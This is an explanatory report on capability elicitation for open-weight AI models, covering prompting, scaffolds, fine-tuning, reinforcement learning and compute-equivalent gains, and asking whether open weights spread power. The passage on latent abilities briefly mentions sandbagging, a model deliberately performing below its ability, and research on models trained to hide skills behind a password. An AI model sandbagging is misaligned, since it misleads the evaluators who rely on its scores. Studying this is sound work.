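# Capability elicitation and the advantage it gives to well-resourced holders of AI models

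## What is capability elicitation, and why does it matter who can do it?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to perform as well as it can on a task. Someone who types a question into a model and reads the reply usually sees less than the model can do. A better prompt, access to software tools, further training or more computing time can each improve the result, sometimes by a lot. Researchers use the term "latent capability" for an ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* describes such abilities as dormant until fine-tuning or prompting brings them out. Elicitation matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Thousands of people and organisations can start from the same model, and how well it works for each of them depends on the elicitation they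 do.

Kimi K3 is a model of this kind. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, unveiled it in July 2026 and planned to publish it for download within ten days. As a hypothetical example, suppose a hospital's IT office and a large security firm both download K3 to look for security flaws in the same patient-records program. The hospital rents machines big enough to run K3, pastes in some code and asks whether it contains a flaw. The firm gives K3 a running copy of the program and a command line, spends weeks rewriting the model's instructions, and lets it work for hours on each part of the code. It also trains K3 further on several thousand flaws its staff found in earlier jobs. In this example, the firm's version finds flaws that the hospital's version misses.

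Both of them downloaded a list of numbers, called weights. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains that training adjusts billions or trillions of these weights until the model can predict text and then produce it. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of any single AI chip, so answering even the hospital's plain question takes serious hardware. In this report, a holder is any person, firm, institution or state, including the developer, that has a copy of a model's weights and can run the model.

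Pretraining, the longest stage of training, produces a base model, which has only learned to predict text. Asked a question, it may continue with more questions, as a web page of exam papers would. Post-training, which is all the training after that, teaches the model to follow instructions. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from Interconnects, a newsletter on how developers build models, reports that new post-training raised the average score of an open model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while most of the pretraining stayed the same. Developers usually publish a post-trained version of an open-weight model, so the hospital starts with a good deal of elicitation that Moonshot has already paid for, and the firm adds more.

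Some of what the firm adds does not change the weights. The firm builds a scaffold (some researchers say "harness"), which is software around K3 that supplies tools, a memory and a loop in which to act. The hours that K3 spends on each part of the code are run-time computing, which is the computing used while a model works on a task, through longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts.

### The techniques and what each one needs

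The cheapest technique is prompting, which means changing the text that the model receives. A prompt can ask the model to plan first, or to break a task into parts. This takes almost no extra computing, but it does take skill and often knowledge of the field, since somebody has to know what a good answer would contain. The skill also goes out of date quickly. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared prompts across several generations of OpenAI models and found that an elaborate prompt full of rules helped the older GPT-4o but didn't help GPT-5, or made its results worse. A simple request to reason step by step still helped a little.

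The next step is to give the model tools, such as a command line, a Python interpreter and an internet connection. A model that can run code can test its guess before it answers. Providing these tools takes ordinary software engineering and a safe environment in which to run the model. Joining them into a scaffold that works for long stretches is harder, because the designer must watch where the model gets stuck, change the scaffold and try again. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) notes that METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete, spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of its models. Scaffolds also use more computing at run time because they call the model repeatedly. Setups in which several copies of a model criticise one another use more still.

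A holder can also let the model answer many times and keep the best answer. If the model has a one-in-ten chance of solving a task on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of ten attempts is right is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Researchers report this as pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts. But the holder benefits only if it can tell which attempt is right. With a verifier, a check that reliably tells right answers from wrong ones (such as a test suite or a proof checker), it will end up with a right answer about 65% of the time. If it picks at random, its chance is still one in ten, even though it has paid for ten attempts. Where no program can do the checking, experts must, and their time may cost more than the computing.

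Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a comparatively small set of examples or tasks. It requires data and someone who knows how to train a model, but it can take little computing power. According to AI Central's newsletter piece *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*, a light form of fine-tuning takes hours on a single high-end GPU, the type of chip that most AI models run on. That can be true only for models far smaller than K3, which would not fit on one GPU. The data can be a larger burden than the computing. Interconnects gives about a million prompts as a rough industry norm for excellent instruction tuning, the kind of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow requests.

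In reinforcement learning, the model tries tasks, and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. According to Interconnects, a few thousand mathematics problems can improve a model well beyond what millions of worked examples achieved. Each problem takes more computing, though, because the model has to attempt it many times, and every attempt needs a score. So reinforcement learning needs little data, but it needs a lot of computing, the engineering to run the training, and above all tasks whose answers someone or something can grade.

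Money buys some of these inputs more easily than others. Anyone with a budget can rent computing by the hour, and many scaffolds are free to download. Judgement and good examples from a narrow field are harder to get. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* introduces a checklist from the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. It separates three ways in which malicious users may differ: technical ability to apply the techniques, expertise in the subject, and access to computing. Honest holders can differ in the same ways, and one that ranks high on one measure may rank low on another. A hospital, for example, may have a small engineering budget but ten years of case notes that no AI laboratory has seen.

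### The elicitation gap

The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under ordinary use and its score after systematic elicitation. Its size depends as much on what the tester counts as ordinary use as on the model itself.

Suppose the patient-records program contains 100 known flaws. The hospital's typed questions find 20, a free scaffold on its default settings would find 45, and the firm's system finds 60. The gap between the firm's system and the typed questions is 40 flaws, and the gap between the firm's system and the free scaffold is 15. Both figures are correct, so a writer can make the advantage of rich holders look large or small by choosing the baseline. For a hospital that knows about the free scaffold and can run it, 15 is the better guide to what it lacks. If another team finds 75 flaws next year, both gaps will grow by 15 even though the published weights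 haven't changed.

In published results, too, the measured effect of elicitation depends on what counts as "ordinary use". *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* quotes an earlier forecasting paper in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, solved 33% of the tasks in a software-repair benchmark under low elicitation and 62.2% under high. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), stronger models wrote scaffolds for a small one, GPT-5.4-mini, which averaged 48.8% across four benchmarks when it answered directly. The scaffolds brought large gains over that baseline, up to near-perfect scores on some tasks. The best automatic scaffold was slightly ahead of a hand-designed one on one benchmark, but careful human design kept an advantage where the reasoning was harder to reduce to fixed steps. Most of the effect therefore disappears if ordinary use means using the hand-designed scaffold.

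The gap can also be small because there is little room left for improvement. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* tested GPT-5 on 1,317 problems. The model scored 94.0% when given only the question and 96.4% when also asked to reason step by step. That 2.4-point gain reduced the number of errors from 79 to about 48, a difference that someone who has to clean up after each error would notice. To compare gains across tests, some researchers convert them into a compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement. The UK AI Security Institute cites a range of five to twenty.

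### Do open weights spread power?

If everyone could reach the firm's 60 flaws, it would matter little who did the eliciting. Much of the public argument over open-weight models roughly assumes that everyone can. In July 2026 many companies, including Meta, Google, OpenAI and NVIDIA, signed Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which credits open weights with competition that keeps the gains of AI "broadly shared rather than concentrated in a few hands". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has made the case for years. In 2024 he argued that open source will ensure "that power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies" (Fortune, 2025). In a long essay in August 2026, he warned that if rival laboratories lead, "the balance of power will favor larger institutions over individuals", as reported in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word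 essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026).

The mechanism behind the claim is sound. A holder of open weights skips the most expensive step, the original training, which Konwinski (2026) estimates costs billions of dollars for a frontier model, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that holders can adapt a model to languages and trades that its developer ignores, and that defenders against cyberattacks depend less on a few closed providers. The UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell models, also acknowledges in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* that open-weight systems "decrease market concentration".

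Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that a file of weights is not yet a working capability, because "open source weights alone are inert". Without computing power, fine-tuning, tools and interfaces, they write, the weights stay unusable to all but a small elite, and the gap between "available weights" and "usable systems" is widening as AI products grow more complex. *Beyond Release* (2025) also distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in August 2026 that open weights help somewhat but "simply shift the concentration somewhat to those with the most compute and chips".

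"Inert" goes too far. Tan and colleagues consider the objection that hosting companies already run open models for anyone at affordable prices. They answer that such services may not last and that their terms can change, but the hospital can still rent K3 today. Cost is the better argument. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), on the economics of finding software flaws, says that open weights "do not eliminate cost" but replace a provider's fees with spending on computing, engineering, maintenance and evaluation. A model that is cheap to run may cost more overall if it produces more false alarms for people to sort through.

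Some of the sceptical literature is instead about who can build and govern models. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), for example, says that an open release can have "redistributed an artifact without redistributing the capacity to produce or contest it". A holder that can neither build nor govern models may still get excellent work from the copy it has.

Amodei's version bears directly on elicitation, but it leaves out a step. *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026) reports that he blames concentration on scaling laws, the pattern by which a model's performance improves with the resources used to build it. Those resources are already spent by the time the weights are public, so computing power continues to favour the same few holders only if it still gives them an advantage after the download. It does let a holder with more chips run more copies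 at once and get through more work. Whether it also gets better work out of each copy has to be tested, and neither Amodei's post nor the companies' letter offers a measurement. Both sides also have commercial interests. Meta releases open models, NVIDIA sells the chips that run them, and Anthropic's business rests on models whose weights it keeps private.

The dispute therefore depends on how much performance a holder can get from a model with its own skill, data, computing and judges. If a few days' work with free software can get most of the performance the model is capable of, the letter's signatories are largely right about capability, whatever else may be wrong with their case. If a large part of that performance requires a large budget, Amodei is largely right on this point.

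A holder may not know everything its model can do. A high test score proves that a model can do a task, but a low score may mean that the model cannot do it, that the tester did not try hard enough (under-elicitation), or that the model performed below its ability (sandbagging). *The Elicitation Game*, which tests elicitation methods on models trained to hide an ability behind a password, cites numerous cases in which people elicited latent capabilities from models, "sometimes long after initial release". *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

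An attacker can download K3 too, so the hospital needs to know what a more capable user could find in its software with the model. The 20 flaws it found itself are a poor guide to that. If the security firm published its result, the hospital would know that K3 can be used to find at least 60 flaws, but its own setup would still find only 20. If the hospital copied the firm's whole system, it could find the same 60, but it wouldn't know whether someone else had already found 75.

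## Does elicitation reveal an ability or teach a new one?

The security firm in the hospital example trained K3 on several thousand flaws from its own files. That training may have taught K3 things about insecure code that it hadn't learned before. Or K3 may have already learned nearly all of them in pretraining, from code and security writing on the internet, and the examples only got it to apply them. The firm would see the same improvement in both cases, but the next holder would need much more data in the first. If K3 had already learned these things, the hospital might get most of the improvement from a few dozen examples. If it hadn't, someone would have to supply the missing information, and the firm has the files that contain it.

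In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) write that actors with limited resources may be able to elicit a latent ability, while teaching a missing one takes more information. A low test score doesn't show whether an ability is latent or missing. Improvement after training doesn't either, because a model can improve with more data in both cases.

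### Training a handful of parameters

Ordinary fine-tuning can adjust billions of parameters (also called weights), which leaves plenty of room to add new knowledge to a model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elizabeth Donoway and co-authors, describes experiments that removed most of that room by letting training change only a small, randomly chosen set of parameters. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the same model after full fine-tuning this limited training recovered. For example, if the pretrained model scored 20% and the fully fine-tuned model scored 80%, a score of 50% would mean recovering half of the gap.

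Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the gap, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of plain text. That is enough to specify what kind of answer to give but not to teach much of a subject, so most of what the tuned models used must have been in them already. The pattern held across model families, sizes and types of task, and for reasoning models. A logistic (S-shaped) curve fitted the relation between the number of trained parameters and the share of the gap recovered.

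These numbers measure information, not the compute or data that training requires. To train ten parameters, a holder still needs the examples, and it has to run the entire model over them to calculate how each parameter should change. "Up to half" is also the best case, and it is measured against the gain from full fine-tuning, so reaching 95% of that gain is little achievement if the full fine-tuning was mediocre.

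### Counting the bits

The number of trained parameters is only a rough measure of information, because a parameter rarely holds as much as its size allows. Donoway and colleagues propose a measure that counts bits directly, called excess description length. They explain it with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model. Alice has a set of questions with the correct answers, and Bob has only the questions. Alice sends Bob each answer in a code based on the model's prediction, which gives likelier answers shorter codes. An answer to which the model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits, which is one bit if p is a half and three bits if p is an eighth. Both then train their copies on that answer and move to the next question.

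Some of the total cost is surprise that training never removes, because even the finished model can't predict every answer. Subtracting it gives the excess description length (EDL):

EDL = (ℓ₁ − L) + (ℓ₂ − L) + … + (ℓₙ − L)

Here ℓ₁ is the model's loss on the first answer just before it trains on that answer, ℓ₂ is its loss on the second, and so on. L is the finished model's average loss per answer on new questions. If the answers are random, EDL is about zero however long the training lasts, because nothing in them helps the model with new questions.

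One of the paper's toy cases is a learner that can follow several rules and has to identify which one applies. Someone who types "2 + 2" may want "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose the model can follow eight such rules and assigns them equal probability, and each rule gives a different answer to the first question. The first correct answer then has a probability of one eighth, so it takes three bits to encode. It rules out the other seven rules. From then on the model predicts every answer, so L is zero and EDL is 3 − 0 = 3 bits. More examples add nothing to EDL, so the average falls from 3 bits per example after one example to 0.3 after ten and 0.03 after a hundred.

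Teaching looks different. Suppose the model has to learn 100 unrelated facts, each question tests one of them at random, and an answer costs three bits until the model has seen that fact and nothing afterwards. For this kind of task the paper derives

EDL ≈ KΔ[1 − (1 + n/K)e^(−n/K)]

where K is the number of facts (100), Δ the bits saved on each (3) and n the number of examples. Ten examples teach about ten facts, which help with only a tenth of new questions, and the average is about 0.14 bits per example. It climbs to about 0.9 at 179 examples and then sinks as repeats become common. The total approaches 300 bits, a hundred times what it took to pick the right rule, and the model needs about 519 examples on average before it has seen every fact.

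If the average falls from the start, the fine-tuning is probably eliciting an ability, and if it rises for a while, it is probably teaching one. *Bits That Count*, the companion paper with the experiments, reports both patterns in real models. In many cases, a few bits from a single example unlocked a large part of a model's best performance. In the most convincing experiment, the researchers first taught models a skill such as multiplication. Fine-tuning on a later task, which had looked like teaching without that skill, then looked like eliciting and took 10 to 100 times less information.

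A holder can calculate EDL from ordinary training logs, but only after collecting examples and training on them. The curve can also mislead, because a model that first has to learn to write "The answer is X" makes quick early progress, which looks like elicitation even when the model hasn't yet learned the hard part of the task. The theory covers only training on worked examples and doesn't yet extend to reinforcement learning.

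A model may need a lot of training to show a behaviour because it lacks the habit, even though it has the ability. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) looked for habits that a model rarely shows. Its Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it cannot run. For this behaviour, training 5% of the parameters in a small add-on brought out 64% of the effect of training the whole add-on. For angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, which an earlier search had not found in the model, the figure was zero. That fits the theory. But Google's Gemma 3 needed at least a quarter of the parameters to learn to answer English questions in Greek, even though the study set out to compare behaviours that its models were capable of.

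### Elicitation without correct answers

If the ability is already there, a model might be able to produce its own training examples. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a method that needs no correct answers from people. The method starts with a handful of random labels, such as "true" or "false" for a set of claims, and then labels more claims one at a time. It gives a higher score to a set of labels when the model can predict each label from all the others. It also enforces simple logic, for example that two different answers to one question can't both be true. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the labels it had produced.

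On tests of common misconceptions and of checking mathematical solutions, the method did as well as training on the correct labels. With only a good prompt, the same base models often did no better than guessing. When the model had to tell which of two blog posts a man had written, the method reached 80% accuracy, compared with an estimated 60% for people. The team at first thought the results were too good to be true, and re-ran the experiment with the correct labels deleted from the file.

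They also built a task designed to make the method fail. They counted any poem that mentions the sun as the better one, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The model did no better than chance, because nothing it had learned about good poems favored mentions of the sun. K3 may well be able to recognize insecure code in general, but it can't apply one hospital's rule that a certain data field must not leave the ward network unless somebody supplies that rule. The hospital is better placed than the firm to supply it, however small the hospital's computing budget. Compared with correct labels, the method also did somewhat worse on a model with 8 billion parameters and about as well on one with 70 billion, so holders who can only run small models may gain less from it.

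### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

The disagreement is sharpest over reinforcement learning, which is also expensive. Interconnects argues that this training elicits abilities by reinforcing behaviours that were already latent after pretraining. It acknowledges that post-training can teach new skills, but says it is hard to know when a skill is really new.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at the same problems and comparing the shares solved at least once (pass@k). The trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. In one training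 run, success on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve, but it no longer solved some that it had previously solved only rarely.

Lucky guesses could produce such a result, so the team read the reasoning by hand. Of the 25 hard school-level problems that the base model got right at least once, it solved 24 with sound reasoning at least once. The team also claims that the base models could already produce the trained models' reasoning, but the support for this is weaker because part of it comes from only two problems.

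If the good answers are already in the base model, a better way of drawing them out might replace the training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed power sampling for this. A model gives every complete answer some probability, and power sampling raises that probability to a power, which makes likely answers much likelier. This can give a different result from picking the likeliest next word each time. In a simplified version of the paper's example, an answer can start with A, which has one continuation with probability 0.44, or with B, which has two continuations with probability 0.28 each. Picking word by word favours B, by 0.56 to 0.44. Squaring the probabilities of complete answers favours A, at 0.44² ≈ 0.19 against 2 × 0.28² ≈ 0.16. In practice, the method repeatedly rewrites an answer from a random point onward and uses the probabilities to decide whether to keep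 each new version.

Karan and Du reported that this method, which needs no training, examples or verifier, nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and beat it on a programming test. The method was slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) made it 7 to 40 times faster at comparable accuracy. A variant in *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) scored 75.8% on MATH500 with a 7-billion-parameter model. These results looked very promising for holders who can't afford a training run.

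Results are weaker on harder problems. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test Time Sharpening LLMs* (2026) found that power sampling beats favouring likely next words only where the base model already suits the task reasonably well. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter base model and its reinforcement-trained version on 120 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition. They ran both models side by side and let the trained model choose the next token (a word or piece of a word) only where the two models' top choices differed, which was at about 4% of tokens. The base model generated the rest.

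| What produced the answers | Correct on a single attempt |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model with power sampling at likely decision points | 9.8% |
| Base model forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, using its own top choice where the two models differ | 14.7% |
| Base model, using the trained model's choice where they differ | 18.4% |
| Reinforcement-trained model | 19.3% |

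Giving the base model one opening word typical of the trained model recovered about a third of the gain. Using the trained model's choices wherever the two models disagreed recovered 90.5% of it, with a margin of error from 77% to 109%. This supports the elicitation side in one respect, since the base model could write nearly everything a good solution needs. But Zhang and colleagues knew which tokens to change only because they were also running the trained model, and someone had to pay for its training first. Their power-sampling result also applies to only one configuration, with a limit on answer length under which the sampler often failed to reach a final answer.

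Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that training can add abilities. They looked for the limit of what each model could solve in 256 attempts. In each of three rounds, they gave the model a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems it rarely solved and ten it had just failed to solve, then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points.

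The gain is large, but it can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning, because the training also used a teacher's solutions. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning expands the range of problems a model can solve. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which long, carefully controlled reinforcement learning runs expanded that range without a teacher, and Yue and colleagues leave open whether more training would overturn their result. For small models and ordinary training runs, the evidence favours Yue and colleagues' conclusion. None of the models in these experiments has more than 32 billion parameters, about a ninetieth of K3's 2.8 trillion, so the experiments can't establish what a leading laboratory's far larger runs add.

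### A problem solved once in a thousand attempts

Suppose a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts. In 256 attempts, the limit that Cai and colleagues used, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999²⁵⁶, or about 23%. About three times in four, their test would therefore count the problem as one the model can't solve. With 3,000 attempts, the same model would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

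Reinforcement learning would have trouble with this problem too. In a common form, the model makes a group of attempts and is trained to favour those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails and scores zero, none beats the average and the model learns nothing. With eight attempts per group, this happens more than 99% of the time, and the problem would have to come up about 125 times on average before one attempt succeeded. A single worked solution from outside gives the model something to learn from immediately.

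The one success may also be luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guess is also right once in a thousand tries. A program that passes a thorough set of tests is much stronger evidence of ability, since guessing rarely produces one.

If a model had unlimited attempts, the word "latent" would be useless because, as Yue and colleagues point out, even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a random sequence has a one in 10⁵⁰⁰ chance of matching a particular 100-token answer, which nobody would call an ability. The password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game* are at the other extreme, since the researchers know the abilities are present because they hid them. For everything in between, it makes sense to call an ability latent only if we specify how many attempts and examples the model gets and how success is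 recognised.

Whether an ability counts as new or latent can depend on whether it is measured by attempts or by teaching. Cai's models learned to solve problems that the base models had failed in 256 attempts, so by that measure the ability was new. Measured by teaching, it looks closer to latent, because twenty worked solutions per round helped a lot, although the reinforcement learning that followed makes the amount of teaching hard to measure. A good teacher would make such an ability fairly easy to obtain for a holder with little computing, but the holder would still have to pay for the reinforcement learning and for hundreds of attempts at every problem to find the right twenty.

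In the hospital example, being able to recognise success matters most. The firm can test every suspected flaw on its running copy of the patient-records program. The hospital only pasted in code, so it would get a thousand plausible reports with one real flaw among them.

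## How much does elicitation raise measured performance?

Published results on elicitation are hard to compare. If one technique adds ten points on a mathematics test and another adds five on a general-knowledge quiz, the points alone don't show which is better. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to make such gains comparable by expressing each one as an equivalent amount of training compute.

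### Gains converted into training compute

The compute-equivalent gain expresses a technique's benefit in terms of training compute. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a larger training run would need an estimated C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

The simplest way to estimate how much an elicitation technique raises performance is to find a small model that, with the technique, beats a large model without it. In one case that Davidson and colleagues use, a 6-billion-parameter model wrote 100 answers to each school mathematics problem, and a copy fine-tuned to recognise correct solutions picked one. Together they beat a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model. Training the larger model took about 26 times as much compute, so the technique helped at least as much as a 26-fold increase in training compute would. Fine-tuning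 the copy took about 0.05% of the original training compute, but answering each question then took about 200 times as much compute as before.

Where no such pair of models exists, the trend can stand in for it. If a score rises by b points for each tenfold increase in training compute, a technique that adds g points is worth

compute-equivalent gain = 10^(g/b)

Suppose a score rises 10 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. A technique that adds 7 points is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^0.7, or about 5. On a test where a tenfold increase adds only 2 points, the same 7 points are equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^3.5, or more than 3,000. The second figure is larger because extra training raises that score less, not because the technique is better. Davidson and colleagues encountered this problem with a model that had been fine-tuned on scientific papers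 and answered by majority vote among its own attempts. The formula gave a gain of 6 on one mathematics benchmark and 1.2 million on another, and they concede that some of these estimates look implausibly high.

Most of the fourteen techniques in the study had a gain above 5, and many had one above 20. Epoch AI, a research organisation that took part in the study, put the typical range at 5 to 30 in a summary published under the same title. Fine-tuning usually used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The study cites an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, of which 1% is $500,000 and 0.01% is $5,000. A hospital's IT office might be able to afford $5,000 but probably not $500,000.

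These costs also exclude people's time. One technique in the study depended on 800,000 human judgements of single steps in mathematical solutions. At five seconds each, these would take more than 1,100 hours of work by people who can follow the mathematics.

The study's main weakness is that Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments. They took scores from papers that introduced new techniques, whose authors had an incentive to choose tests on which the technique did well, and they generally kept the highest gain they could find from each test. Such choices can change the estimate a lot. They first estimated a gain of at least 9 on many benchmarks from prompting a model to reason step by step, using Google's PaLM models. The biggest PaLM model was trained on too little text for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it is. When they repeated the estimate with data from another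 family of models and mostly less mathematical tests, they got between 1.2 and 2 on seven benchmarks and a meaningless number on the eighth, where the larger model did worse than the smaller one.

The gains were also limited to certain tasks. A model that learned to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools showed a gain of more than 20 on factual and mathematical questions but none on translation, although one of its tools was a translation system. Gains from different techniques don't necessarily multiply, either. Two techniques with gains of 5 each may together give far less than 25 if both correct the same mistakes. Eli and Joel, who extended the analysis for the risk-assessment group SaferAI, concluded that the existing data were too limited for forecasting and that tests were needed of how well the techniques combine.

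"5 to 30 times" is a fair summary of what new techniques did for the models of 2020 to 2023 on favourable tests. Developers now build many of those techniques into a model before release, so the figure is not a reliable estimate of what the hospital would gain from K3 today.

### How much the developer has already done

In March 2024 METR published an experiment that separated the developer's contribution to elicitation from an outsider's. METR tested the GPT-4 base model and two later versions with OpenAI's post-training on 195 moderately easy tasks, such as building a small web server, repairing a misconfigured machine, or answering a hard science question using a browser.

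In METR's simplest scaffold, the base model completed about 5% of the tasks and the June 2023 release about 30%. METR estimates that OpenAI's post-training added 26 percentage points, roughly the same gain as replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best scaffold. METR's staff then tried to improve the released model's performance by adding tools for browsing and editing files, rewriting the prompts, and having the model propose eight actions at every step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose the best of the eight. The score rose by another 8 points, to 38%, but this gain was not statistically significant, with a margin of error of about 6 points on each score.

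On these figures, OpenAI had supplied about three quarters of the total improvement before METR began. With a post-trained open-weight model such as K3, the hospital and the security firm would both start at the equivalent of 30% and compete over the remaining improvement.

This split may overstate the developer's contribution. METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, and a more patient team might have got well above 5%. The 8 points METR gained may also understate what an outsider could do, because METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's service, which accepted worked examples but didn't offer reinforcement learning. The firm has K3's weights and can train them however it likes. METR expected that substantial room for improvement remained, and concluded only tentatively that outsiders don't easily make a model dramatically better once its developer has competently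 trained it to act as an agent.

Scaffolds can easily make measured performance worse. The same model did noticeably worse with two popular free scaffolds of the time, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain library, than with METR's simplest scaffold.

### Swapping one scaffold for another

Scaffolds have had a much larger effect in some tests than in METR's. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 gives results on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real problems in open-source software. It compares the strongest model of each period in a minimal scaffold with the strongest model in the best scaffold built outside the Institute. In late 2024 the better scaffold raised the average success rate by almost 40%. A new model in the minimal scaffold usually scored lower than the previous generation's strongest model in the best scaffold.

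The two lines were converging in the Institute's latest tests. The Institute couldn't tell whether this was because scaffolds had begun to matter less, because scores were nearing the benchmark's maximum, or because scaffold builders had not yet caught up with the newest models.

More recent experiments support the first explanation, at least for coding. METR's note *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) tested whether METR's own scaffolds were lowering models' measured performance. Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI, respectively, tune to their own models. METR compared Claude Code with ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again, using Claude Opus 4.5 in both. It compared Codex with its own Triframe scaffold, using GPT-5 in both. It measured the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person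 would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

METR resampled its results many times to see how much of the differences chance could explain. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples and Codex in only 14.5%, and neither difference was statistically significant. METR also quadrupled Claude Code's limit to 32 million tokens to check whether it had been given too little compute, but the result hardly changed. The products may have shown no clear advantage partly because companies build them for people who check on the work. GPT-5 in Codex, for example, often finished by offering further help, although no user was present.

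Even a real difference between scaffolds means little unless it exceeds the difference between two runs of the same scaffold. If a model has an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks in a 500-task benchmark, about 50 results will change between two runs with the same setup. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, tested seven models in three scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. Switching scaffolds changed about as many results as rerunning the same one. Where the data allowed them to put a limit on the difference between two scaffolds, the limit was 2 to 5 points. The cost of a run varied more, by as much as three or four times for some models.

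*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, a 2026 position paper, takes the opposite view. It cites a score of 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 on a harder version of SWE-bench in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. For Kimi K2 Thinking, a predecessor of K3, it cites differences of up to 15 points on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and Han object that earlier comparisons didn't measure how much scores would change in a simple rerun. That is a good objection when differences are small, but chance would rarely separate two runs of 500 tasks by more than about six points, so it can't explain a difference of 15. Liu and Han found exceptions of this size themselves. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another.

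These large differences seem to come from particular pairings of model and scaffold. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a test of long office tasks that cross languages, Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 92.3% of the time in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, a rival company's product. The open-weight GLM-5.1 scored between 78.1% and 79.0% in all four scaffolds tested, but another open model, from the Qwen family, varied by almost 13 points.

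Training probably explains much of this. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) describes a project called Polar, which applied reinforcement learning to one model while it worked inside different scaffolds. The training added 0.6 points in Qwen Code, the model's own scaffold, and 22.6 points in Codex. The developer had probably already fitted the model to Qwen Code, so there was little left to gain there. This suggests that a holder with few resources would do well to start with the scaffold the model's developer used. A holder that uses a different one may have to pay for training to reach the same performance.

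A better match between model and scaffold can also make a model more reliable without improving its best results. On 36 long AI research tasks, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that the best score from three attempts differed by at most 0.035 between scaffolds. The average score varied more, and for Kimi-K2.7-Code it was 0.055 higher in the model's own scaffold than in Claude Code. This difference would matter more to a hospital that can afford only one attempt than to a firm that makes many and keeps the best.

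These experiments all compare general-purpose scaffolds that professional engineers had already polished, several of which anyone can download for free. They give a good idea of how much performance a holder loses by picking the wrong one. They provide much less evidence about scaffolds that a specialist team builds over several months for a single job, and none about training the weights for that job, as OpenAI did with its own open model, gpt-oss.

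### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

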